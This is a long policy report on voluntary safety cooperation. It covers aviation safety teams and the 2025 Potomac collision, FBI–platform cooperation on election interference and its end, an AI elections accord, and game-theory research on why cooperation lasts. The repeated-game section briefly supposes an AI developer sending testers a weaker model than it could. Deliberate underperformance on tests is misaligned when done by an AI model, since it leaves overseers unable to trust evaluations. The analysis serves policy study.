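Airlines adopt CAST's solutions voluntarily, but also under some pressure from the regulator. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks CAST has identified. An airline can choose a different solution, but it may face closer surveillance if it hasn't considered the risks.

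### What the 83 per cent measures

The ten-year period ended on 30 September 2007. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the fatal accident rate had by then fallen by about 65 per cent, from one in nearly 2 million departures in 1997 to one in about 4.5 million. Those rounded rates imply a fall of slightly less than 60 per cent, so the newspaper's percentage probably uses a different baseline. By either figure, the industry had made great progress but missed the original goal.

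The better-known claim is that *fatality risk* fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. This figure uses a different measure from the fatal accident rate and covers a different period. Fatality risk is broadly a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, so it depends on the number of deaths in each accident as well as the number of accidents.

Suppose airlines make ten million flights in each of two years and have two fatal accidents each year. Everyone on both aircraft dies in the first year, but only one passenger in ten dies in the second. The fatal accident rate is the same in both years, but the fatality risk has fallen by 90 per cent. Safer cabins and faster evacuations can therefore reduce fatality risk without preventing crashes.

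It is unclear exactly how the 83 per cent was calculated. The choice of years also matters, because fatal accidents had become rare. If they fell from six a year to an average of two, about one year in seven would have none by chance alone. NASA, a member of the team, quotes a prize nomination that calls 2008 the safest year in commercial aviation history. A comparison that ends in a record year can make the longer trend look better than it is, unless the calculation averages several years.

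The airlines' trade association, another member, wrote that nomination. The nomination helped CAST win the 2008 Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation award. NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety regulator, gives CAST only part of the credit, attributing the reduction to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that Safer Skies, the government initiative that included CAST's work, addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal airline accidents from 1988 to 1997, so it was aimed at the right dangers. But if the share was close to three-quarters, solving all those problems would have cut fatal accidents by only about 75 per cent, and the rest of an 80 per cent reduction would have had to come from elsewhere. CAST probably helped airlines adopt good measures sooner and in a sensible order, but nobody can say with confidence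 how much of the improvement it caused.

### A new target and the search for warning signs

CAST's 2008 overview paired the 80 per cent goal with a promise to keep reducing risk after the 2007 deadline. The Flight Safety Foundation (2011) reported that CAST had a new charter, with a new target of halving fatality risk between 2010 and 2025 and a plan to increase its influence abroad. This was a mild form of goal succession, because the team kept working on the same danger. The members also still had to follow through on 75 safety measures they had already agreed.

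As accidents became rarer, however, studying them became less useful. A team has little to work with when there are only one or two a year, and it can't learn about a new danger this way until people have died. CAST therefore turned to flights that landed safely. For example, an aircraft's recorder or a pilot's report can show that the pilot had to climb suddenly to avoid another aircraft.

The FAA and the industry collect such evidence through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details from the companies' data, combines them and gives participants the results. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, ASIAS can draw on:

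- hundreds of thousands of safety reports that pilots and controllers have filed;
- the FAA's radar records of over 120 million flights;
- data recorded on board during more than 32 million flights.

The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. FAA's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2025) describes how, in June 2024, the government and industry brought together ASIAS, CAST and the equivalent teams for private flying and helicopters under a new Aviation Safety Team. CAST remains part of it, and the wider team was still meeting in July 2026, according to the helicopter industry association VAI (2026).

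### Protection for people who report mistakes

Pilots who report their own mistakes could lose their jobs, and airlines that share embarrassing data could have that data published in a newspaper. Aviation has separate protections against these two risks.

The main reporting program for employees is the Aviation Safety Action Program, which airlines can choose to run. A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reviews each report. To be accepted, a report must be timely and detailed, and any violation must have been inadvertent. Reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse or deliberate falsification don't qualify. Nobody can use an accepted report as the basis for disciplinary action.

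A federal law lets the FAA keep voluntarily supplied safety information confidential, even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA must first explain in an order what it will protect and why. It can still publish totals and summaries that don't identify anyone.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed such an order for the new Aviation Safety Team, with no end date. In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the agency argues that members would be reluctant to share sensitive information that might become public. An indefinite term suits this work better than temporary protections like those in the Y2K Act, because the danger in flying doesn't end after a particular date.

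But the proposal also covers whether a company has adopted a recommended safety measure. If the FAA keeps all of this information private, outsiders can't check whether voluntary adoption works. Publishing how many airlines have adopted each measure, without naming them, would tell the public much of what it needs to know and would do little to reduce anyone's willingness to share information.

Confidentiality also limits the accident investigators. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can ask ASIAS only for information related to specific accidents involving US airlines, so it can't use the agreement to search the protected data for signs of a future crash. The ASIAS board's industry co-chair, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, considered this narrow scope the agreement's most noteworthy feature. The board, made up of industry and government representatives, must also approve each request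 and any publication.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Skores, reporting for CNN, calls it the deadliest US commercial aviation accident in more than 20 years.

The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. The gap was even smaller farther out over the river. The collision happened at about 278 feet.

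Several sets of data had recorded close encounters near the airport:

| Data | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls, out of 16,116 reports about the airport |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls, out of 172,518 |
| Radar data available to ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
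| FAA flight-path data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet |

These totals need care because the radar counts don't separate mistakes from close passes allowed under an approved procedure. Near the airport, pilots who could see another aircraft could take responsibility for avoiding it. Different sources may also have counted some of the same events. Only about one in 190 of the pilots' reports described a close call with a helicopter, so these were easy to overlook unless somebody searched for them.

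Some of the evidence was even reassuring. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. Near Reagan National, it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 tracked, so anyone using this ranking to look for dangerous airports would have started with others.

But the ranking missed the low-altitude encounters that mattered most, because the system doesn't give these instructions close to the ground, where they could cause a crash. ASIAS had found some risk around bridges further from the airport. To find it closer in, ASIAS would have needed the system's milder traffic warnings, but about half the commercial aircraft there were not set up to record them for analysis.

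Radar didn't have this blind spot. But Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that ASIAS was not actively monitoring the radar data it had. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, took part in ASIAS but couldn't see those data. It also waited three to six months for the information it had contributed to appear in the programme's results.

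### An important partner outside the programme

The Army did not participate in ASIAS, the programme meant to reveal shared risks, even though the Defense Department was a member of CAST. Military flights made up 79 per cent of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport over a 13-month period.

The Army did not collect flight data to monitor how safely its helicopters flew, although Pentagon policy required this. An Army official told investigators that the Pentagon had not funded the monitoring. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. The FAA analysed 523 helicopter flights along the part of the route that included the crash site and found that 49 per cent had exceeded the height limit at least once.

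Other helicopter operators often didn't know that their flights had set off warnings in airliners. One changed its procedures when it found out. This is a single case, but it suggests that telling the right operator can matter more than adding another report to a central database.

The growth of ASIAS before the accident is therefore poor evidence that it was detecting the risks that mattered, because a programme can gain hundreds of members and still lack the one whose data would reveal a danger. AI testing could have the same weakness if several developers submit all their models but the developer of the most dangerous model does not take part.

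### What the team missed and what the FAA ignored

CAST and ASIAS bear some responsibility for failing to notice the pattern. The newer approach was meant to find system-wide dangers before an accident, and midair collisions had been among the early targets. But ASIAS doesn't investigate individual events, and CAST had no power to move a helicopter route or close a runway. Both also depended on members to take part and act.

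The FAA had that power and had received direct warnings. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of local controllers proposed moving or removing the route, and it repeated the proposal in later years. Members told investigators that senior FAA managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked for "hotspot" warnings on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used hotspots only for movements on the ground.

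The agency was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year but could not produce records showing that it had reviewed this one. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system sent the agency's safety staff 874 reports of potentially risky encounters around the airport, and they classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy writes that reviewers focused more on whether pilots and controllers had followed the rules than on how dangerous the encounters were.

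Better work by ASIAS might not have prevented the collision, since the FAA had already turned down proposals from the controllers who knew the airport best. National data could have strengthened the controllers' case. But keeping the route was the FAA's decision, and the investigation gives much more reason to blame the agency's management of air traffic than the voluntary partnership.

The FAA says it removed that section of the route in March 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would combine safety management from five parts of the agency into one organisation. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the board approved 50 recommendations the same month. The board wants the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a near miss.

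It also asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and put all close encounters in a public database. The FAA could build much of it from its own radar data, without exposing pilots' confidential reports or weakening the protections that encourage pilots to report. Airlines, researchers and local controllers could then look for dangerous patterns without waiting for ASIAS to do so.

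## Cooperation between technology companies and US agencies on election interference

Everyone in CAST wanted fewer air crashes, but American politicians had no lasting agreement about whether officials should talk to social media companies about elections. Foreign governments kept trying to influence American voters, yet in 2025 the US government closed most of the offices it had set up to counter those efforts.

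The cooperation began after the 2016 presidential election. Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026) describes how Russia paid "troll farms", groups of people who flooded social media with fake or divisive posts, and how its military intelligence agency probed election systems in all 50 states. There is no evidence that this changed any votes. The FBI calls such covert, criminal or coercive activity "foreign malign influence".

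### The channels built after 2016

The fullest public account of the FBI's role is *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Before the 2016 election, the FBI mostly talked to social media companies about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. When Russia's election interference campaign became public, the companies contacted the FBI to find out what had happened, and in 2017 the FBI created a Foreign Influence Task Force.

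At first the FBI offered the companies classified information, which they couldn't act on because few of their employees had the clearance to see it. The companies also complained that the FBI asked for information without giving any. In 2018 the FBI gave several companies unclassified details, such as the account names and internet addresses of foreign operatives, and asked for nothing in return. One company called this a "key trust building moment".

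A typical tip went through these steps:

1. An intelligence agency discovered a foreign operation and removed anything from its report that might expose its sources.
2. The FBI gave the account details to the company.
3. The company investigated and decided whether the accounts broke its rules.
4. If the company found connected accounts, it could tell the FBI that more information was available with a court order.
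5. The FBI obtained the order and used the new data to look for further leads, some of which it could share with the companies.

In 2020, a video threatening American voters appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The FBI learned that two Iranians had made the video. It gave a social media company technical details that helped the company find the video and take it down. The Justice Department later charged the two men.

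After the 2018 midterms the FBI also began meeting companies every quarter. It met each one separately so they could discuss their problems without competitors in the room. In the three months before the 2020 election it held 29 meetings with 13 companies. Most of these companies were near San Francisco, and its task force had only occasional contact with fewer than six companies elsewhere. This gap mattered because one company had warned the FBI that a foreign actor was building up contacts on smaller platforms.

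The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), founded in 2018, helped states protect voting systems and polling places. It also talked to the platforms about election misinformation before the 2020 and 2022 elections, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinated intelligence on foreign influence. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command ran a joint team, later called the Election Security Group, which shared intelligence and attacked foreign operations online.

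### Who decided what to remove

The companies made the final decisions under their own terms of service. In the records the inspector general examined, one company told the FBI that it had done nothing with a tip. Another removed some of the accounts the FBI had identified but kept others because they hadn't broken its rules.

FBI officials said they focused on actors rather than content, meaning they looked for foreign operatives and did not monitor opinions. In practice, they sometimes shared content with companies too. On 13 October 2020, the FBI sent ten documents to six companies. Seven were about Iranian operatives and included hashtags the FBI expected the operatives to use.

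The difference matters because foreign operatives often repeat what Americans are already saying. Suppose a Russian account posing as a voter in Ohio reposts a real American's complaint about postal ballots. If the company closes the fake account, the American's post stays up. But if the FBI warns the company about a hashtag they both use, a cautious company might restrict both posts. The American's post is lawful speech, which the First Amendment protects from government suppression.

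Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had a specific policy for these exchanges until February 2024, more than five years after they began. Officials relied on general guidance about free speech, most of which concerned investigations. The inspector general found no constitutional problem with sharing information in itself, but warned that companies could reasonably take some messages as pressure to remove posts.

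### The Missouri lawsuit and the break in contact

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration on 5 May 2022, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. The two states and five social media users argued that officials had pushed companies to suppress lawful posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election.

On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023). It barred many agencies and officials from ten kinds of contact with social media companies, including flagging protected speech for removal and asking what a company had done about it. They could still warn companies about national security threats, cyberattacks on election systems and "foreign attempts to influence elections".

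The FBI stopped its regular meetings anyway, probably because the exceptions were hard to use safely. An agent who reported a foreign account might also be flagging an American's words, and a mistake could mean violating a federal court order. The order also named the head of the Foreign Influence Task Force and a supervisor in the San Francisco office, which arranged the meetings, so the people best placed to continue the work had particular reason to be careful.

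Contact did not stop completely. In the autumn of 2023, one company told the FBI about websites and accounts that it believed belonged to a foreign operation.

### The partial return in 2024

A federal appeals court narrowed the injunction in September 2023, and the Supreme Court suspended it in October. The Justice Department then wrote a procedure for sharing tips, which took effect in February 2024. FBI staff could contact a company only if specific, credible facts gave them high confidence that a foreign government was involved and a supervisor approved. In each message, they had to state that the FBI was not requesting or expecting any particular action.

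The inspector general considered this an improvement but wanted the public to know about it, because the procedure was classified. The department released a public account of the conditions later in 2024, as Newsday reported.

The platforms soon acted on the tips. West Hawaii Today's *FBI resumes flagging foreign disinformation to social media giants* reports that X closed 968 accounts that the Justice Department had linked to Russia's security service and the state broadcaster RT. Meta removed a network of fake pages and accounts on Facebook and Instagram after a tip from the FBI. These cases show that the exchanges could still work under stricter rules, though the number of closed accounts doesn't indicate how many voters had seen them.

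On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the injunction by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in court. They needed to show that a platform would probably restrict their posts in the near future because of something officials did. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement. It also found that contact between the platforms and the government was most intense in 2021 and had largely subsided by 2022. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

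The Justice Department said in July 2024 that the FBI would resume regular meetings with technology companies within weeks, after a suspension of about a year.

### Were the companies coerced?

Critics argue that a government request always puts pressure on a company, because the company knows that officials can investigate it or support laws that hurt its business. It may therefore comply even without a threat. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument. It thought companies could reasonably see the FBI's messages as coercive because the FBI had some power over the companies, although it did not find the messages plainly threatening.

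Alito (2024), dissenting with two other justices in *Murthy v. Missouri*, opens with Doughty's description of "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". Missouri's attorney general also stresses Doughty's finding that nearly all of the suppressed speech was conservative. If that finding is right, officials and platforms were favouring one side in American politics, whether or not they intended to.

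Defenders reply that the companies were free to refuse and sometimes did. The Justice Department says companies have the responsibility and authority to apply their own terms of service. Foreign operatives working abroad have no First Amendment rights that removing their fake accounts could violate. All four companies that the inspector general interviewed were generally satisfied with their dealings with the FBI before the 2018 and 2020 elections.

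The defenders have the better case on foreign operations. Much of the evidence of pressure concerned the White House and Covid-19, and exposing fake Iranian accounts is very different from campaigning against vaccine scepticism. But the inspector general did not examine the FBI's contacts about Americans' posts and relied on the FBI for the relevant records, so his findings can't settle the broader complaint. Companies that depend on good relations with the government may also be reluctant to call its requests coercive.

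Some defenders also overstated the ruling. The Court decided only that the plaintiffs could not get an injunction, but Free Press' *Supreme Court Ruling on Social Media Affirms the First Amendment* (2024) presents the decision as support for the government's responsibility to protect people from online misinformation. FIRE, a free-speech group, takes a more careful position. It accepts that many contacts between officials and platforms are constitutional and asks agencies to be open about them.

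The case ended in a settlement in March 2026. By then Trump was president, and two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take jobs in the health agencies they had sued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA for ten years from threatening to punish social media companies that leave protected speech up. Doughty signed the decree, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026).

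*Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, says the settlement bars "the federal government" from using Biden-era coercion tactics. The settlement's terms are much narrower. They bind three agencies, which do not include the FBI, and cover only the plaintiffs' posts on five platforms. Agencies can still give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish", which is how the FBI had always described its tips.

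### The Munich accord on AI and elections

While the FBI was resuming contact with the platforms, 20 technology companies made a separate promise about AI, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which they announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them, along with platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* gives a later total of 27.

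The companies worried about deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images, audio or video that could trick voters. According to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024), they promised to develop ways to watermark, detect and label such content, and to assess their models for risks of abuse. They also agreed to work together on detection tools, educate the public and be open about this work.

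This cooperation was voluntary. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that the companies pledged to take "reasonable precautions", a phrase so vague that it is hard to judge whether they kept the pledge. A company that labelled every AI-generated video and one that published a page of advice could both claim to have kept it. A useful review would have to test the products, because counting the policies that companies announced would show much less. Reviewers could, for example, ask each model for a fake recording of a candidate and then check whether the platforms labelled it.

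The accord covered the 2024 elections, so it contained no promises for the 2026 midterms. The known preparations for 2026 were efforts by individual companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Have Strengthened Election Security Against AI-Driven Disinformation* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes a centre in San Francisco where more than a dozen OpenAI staff worked in shifts to watch for misuse of ChatGPT. Anthropic set up its first election centre, with analysts in three cities, and Google and Meta announced stronger measures.

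These companies could see how people used their own products, but an influence campaign may write text with one company's model, make images with another's and post both on a third's platform. Unless the companies share information, each sees only part of the campaign. The safeguards were also incomplete. The Brennan Center, a research institute at New York University, found that popular chatbots generally refused to endorse election conspiracy theories but regularly produced text, images and videos that could cast doubt on the voting process.

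### The closures of 2025

Trump's second administration dismantled much of what his first had built. The table shows what happened to the main bodies.

| Body | Main partners | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Social media companies | The FBI disbanded it in 2025 |
| Foreign-influence centre under the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies and the FBI | The administration had closed it by February 2026 |
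| CISA's election team | State and local election officials | The Department of Homeland Security put its members on leave or reassigned them in 2025 |
| Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center | State and local election officials | It lost its federal funding in 2025 |
| Election Security Group | NSA and Cyber Command | There was no public sign of it by mid-May 2026 |

CISA froze its election work in February 2025 and began a review, but had still not made the result public nine months later. In March the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, including one for election officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). The information-sharing centre that lost this support had relayed threat warnings among election offices, many of which have few security staff.

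By the state and local elections of November 2025, CISA had also stopped running its election-day situation room. In *U.S. elections face security test as DHS cuts local cyber support*, O'Neill quotes Paul Lux, the centre's chair and a Florida election supervisor, calling the loss of federal support a "nasty shock". A person familiar with the matter told O'Neill that CISA's remaining election staff could not contact state officials. The department replied that it still gave its partners intelligence and expertise, and that CISA had returned to its core mission of protecting infrastructure, including election systems.

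### What remained at the 2026 midterms

The administration stayed involved in elections, but its other actions made cooperation harder. In February 2026 the FBI sent state officials a routine offer of help with the midterms. A week earlier, its agents had searched an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and seized ballots from 2020. Trump was also saying that Republicans should take over voting in some places. *States' mistrust of Trump's fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence* (Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) quotes a Republican election official who described an "erosion of trust". A state that suspects the FBI of looking for evidence of fraud may hesitate to tell the bureau about weaknesses in its voting systems.

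In April, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators that he didn't know whether their joint election group had been set up. In earlier election cycles, the group was normally at work by then, according to *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026). The NSA had appointed an official to lead its election work, and both agencies said they were still countering foreign threats in other ways.

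In September, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered all of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies to prioritise protecting the midterms, according to a Fox News report recounted in UA.News' *Pentagon receives intelligence to protect the facility from foreign supplies* (2026). The Pentagon would not explain how it was carrying out the order, so it is unclear how much changed.

CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that the plan recommended paper ballots that officials can review and stronger login checks for voter databases. Attackers had tried to break into these databases in every state over the previous decade and had succeeded in at least 20. The plan did not mention the information-sharing centre, although two Democratic members of Congress had demanded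 three weeks earlier that the government restore the centre's funding.

When Americans voted on 3 November 2026, the government could therefore still look for foreign operations and advise states. The FBI could still use court orders to get account data, and companies could report what they found. But the task force that had turned intelligence into usable tips for companies no longer existed, and neither Hegseth's order nor CISA's plan is known to have replaced it. It is not publicly known whether the government was regularly passing tips to social media companies or AI developers.

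### Why the cooperation ended

Legal risk caused the break in 2023, but it doesn't explain the closures of 2025, when the administration could legally have continued the work. By then no injunction was in force, the FBI had a procedure designed to protect free speech, and the tips had resumed. Even Doughty's original order had allowed warnings about foreign interference.

Lost interest explains the companies' cuts better than the government's. Meta and other platforms cut the teams that dealt with disinformation as public attention moved on, though Republicans were also accusing them of censorship. By 2026 AI developers were spending more on election monitoring than in 2024, so the industry as a whole had not lost interest. Saving money doesn't explain the government's cuts well either, since $10 million is very little for a federal department.

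The cooperation broke down mainly because of disagreement over whether election interference was a legitimate subject for it. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to censor Americans. The freeze at CISA followed within weeks. When asked about the funding cut, a White House spokesperson said the information-sharing centre's work no longer served the Department of Homeland Security's priorities.

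The disagreement was also about the government's contact with platforms, which many Republicans came to see as a weapon against them, especially after the disputes over Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The FBI task force, CISA and the military's election team all date from Trump's first term, and in 2026 his officials still described foreign interference as a threat. The FBI–platform partnership was abandoned even though that threat remained when the task force closed.

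The cooperation might have fared better if foreign operations had been separated earlier from arguments about Americans' speech. The FBI could have published its rules in 2018, when it began sharing tips, and shared only account details unless a company asked for more. That would have given critics less reason for suspicion and defenders a record to point to. But it might not have saved the cooperation, because the administration also cut support for protecting voting systems, even though that work did not require anyone to remove a post.

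## Why some arrangements last and others lapse

The FBI's partnership with social media companies ended while foreign governments were still interfering in American elections, so the size of a danger can't by itself explain how long cooperation on it lasts. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have offered other explanations, mostly from research on treaties, federal agencies, charities and cartels. Writers on AI have only begun to apply them.

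### The value of future cooperation

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, built *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) around the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet only once have no reason to cooperate, but players who expect to meet again may have one, because defecting now can lose them the other's cooperation later.

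Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that played the game repeatedly against one another. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won both of his tournaments. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move.

A short calculation shows when cooperation can hold. Suppose that in each round a player gets T for defecting alone, R when both cooperate and P when both defect. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again. Let *d* be the player's patience (how much a benefit in the next round is worth today) multiplied by the chance that the issue continues into the next round.

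A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − *d*) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Cooperation pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, and this simplifies to:

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, so a player's patience multiplied by the chance that the issue continues must be at least 0.5. If patience is 0.9, that chance must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An official who expects to leave soon may care less about later rounds. If that lowers patience to 0.6, the chance must be at least about 0.83.

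In AI testing, a developer could defect by withholding a model or sending a weak version, and a government could defect by using what it learned to punish the developer. If either side starts to think the other will soon lose interest in biological misuse, *d* falls and defecting becomes more tempting, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) applies similar reasoning to international institutions. Governments create them partly to learn what other governments are doing, and keeping an existing institution is easier than negotiating a new one. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explains, writers in this tradition add that members gain experience, adjust their own practices to the rules and can easily take on new issues. These writers therefore expect institutions to outlast the conditions that produced them.

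### Where the repeated game fits badly

The simple game leaves out governments' power to compel companies. A developer may share its models because it fears a law or an export order, regardless of what it expects to gain from later cooperation. Lowering P, the payoff from joint defection, represents this threat. If P is 0 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But the threat gives a developer a reason to cooperate only if cooperating protects it from punishment.

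The developer and the government also have unequal payoffs, so each has its own threshold, and cooperation can last only if both meet theirs. Suppose the developer's payoffs are those above, but the government would gain only 3.5 by defecting alone. The government's threshold is then 0.2, while the developer's is still 0.5. Making the arrangement more attractive to the government would do little to save it, because the developer is the one likely to leave.

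The calculation also assumes that each side notices when the other defects. Testers may not know that a developer sent them a weaker model than it could have, and a developer may not know how officials used its information. Cooperation can then decline without either side retaliating.

A known end date also undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players should defect in the last round because they have no future cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The companies and agencies repairing Y2K faults worked harder as their deadline approached, but they probably weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since each needed its own systems to work and benefited at once when its suppliers were ready.

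Similar doubts apply to competition between AI developers or countries. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task.) These payoffs also give a threshold of 0.5, but it means little because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

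They reject this view. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner would be better off cooperating, and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races. If they are right, reassuring each side that the other will hold back matters more than threatening punishment. Outside testing could supply some of that reassurance if both sides trusted the testers.

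### Linking one issue to another

Single-issue cooperation deals with one risk separately from other issues. Issue linkage ties them together, and the same calculation shows why this can help or hurt cooperation.

A second issue with the same T and P but an R of only 2.5 has a threshold of (5 − 2.5)/(5 − 1), or 0.625, so cooperation on it is harder to sustain. If the parties agree that defection on either issue ends cooperation on both, a player who defects will defect on both at once. The package therefore has T = 10, R = 5.5 and P = 2, which gives a threshold of 4.5/8, or 0.5625.

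The table shows how much more a player gets in total by continuing to cooperate than by defecting. A negative number means cooperation fails.

| | Threshold | At *d* = 0.6 | At *d* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First issue alone | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.44 |
| Second issue alone | 0.625 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| All-or-nothing package | 0.5625 | +0.75 | −0.22 |

At 0.6, linking the issues sustains cooperation on the weaker one, because neither player wants to lose cooperation on the stronger one. At 0.55, cooperation on the stronger issue would have lasted on its own, but when the issues are linked, cooperation fails on both.

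The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied a similar problem in "Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior" (1990), asking whether companies that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. When the companies and markets are identical and costs per unit are constant, contact in more markets makes no difference. A company that cheats will cheat in all of them, so its gain and its punishment grow in proportion. When the markets differ, though, companies can use the spare incentive to cooperate in one market to support collusion in another.

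In their model, contact in several markets never makes collusion harder, because the companies can always treat each market separately. The package at 0.55 fails because it removes that choice. Parties who link issues would therefore benefit from keeping a way to separate them again, though a politician who links issues during a dispute is unlikely to plan for this.

A package also gives the parties more to disagree about. If each of two issues has an independent 10 per cent chance of a breakdown each year, an agreement on either one alone has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years, while a package that ends when either breaks down has a 35 per cent chance. President Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology put nuclear testing at risk because of a disagreement about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

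There is still a case for linking issues. A government that promises never to connect two issues gives up some bargaining power, so a developer might behave worse on the second. Whether protecting cooperation on the first issue justifies this depends on how dangerous it would be to lose that cooperation.

### Why international organisations end

Keohane argued that institutions are easier to keep than to replace. In a fairly direct test of this argument, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared the 218 intergovernmental organisations that had ended with those that survived. She used survival analysis, which estimates how features such as size or purpose change the risk of ending over time. Organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. Endings were more common around wars and decolonisation, but conflict alone did not explain which organisations ended.

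Technical and scientific organisations were less likely than others to end, and security organisations were more likely to. Security organisations tended to close during political upheaval without a successor, while technical ones often closed in peacetime and were replaced by a new body with a similar job. Testing AI models for weapons risks is technical work with a security purpose, so it is unclear from these findings whether cooperation on it is more or less likely to last.

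Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) argues that scholars overestimated how durable institutions are because they studied the ones that survived. Many wrote about why NATO outlived the Cold War, but few compared it with alliances that dissolved once a threat had receded. She also cites organisations that stopped meeting although nobody officially dissolved them, such as the Elbe, Oder and Danube River Commissions.

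Keohane's argument that institutions last because they are hard to replace may hold better for large organisations. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations are dissolved at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 major ones dissolved since 1815. A major organisation has buildings, staff and many members' commitments to lose. A testing agreement between one agency and one company is easy to write and replace, so this gives it little protection.

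Small agreements are also vulnerable when a member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that the risk of an organisation ending rises with the share of members that withdraw. But the departure of a region's dominant country is associated with survival. Many such countries return, often after reforms, and some may have left to force those reforms. A two-party arrangement can't survive a departure in this way, because the remaining party can't continue the cooperation alone.

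### Staff and dormant organisations

Gray argues that some international economic organisations stay open but achieve little because they attract less capable staff. Organisations with overlapping aims compete for these staff, and those that are in places where people want to live and give staff some freedom to make policy attract better people and get more done. Her statistical tests support this theory.

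Good staff may also choose organisations that are already doing well, in which case success would explain the staffing and not the reverse. Location helps to separate these explanations, since the founders usually choose it before anyone knows how the organisation will perform, though not completely, because an attractive city may also be in a richer country that gives more money.

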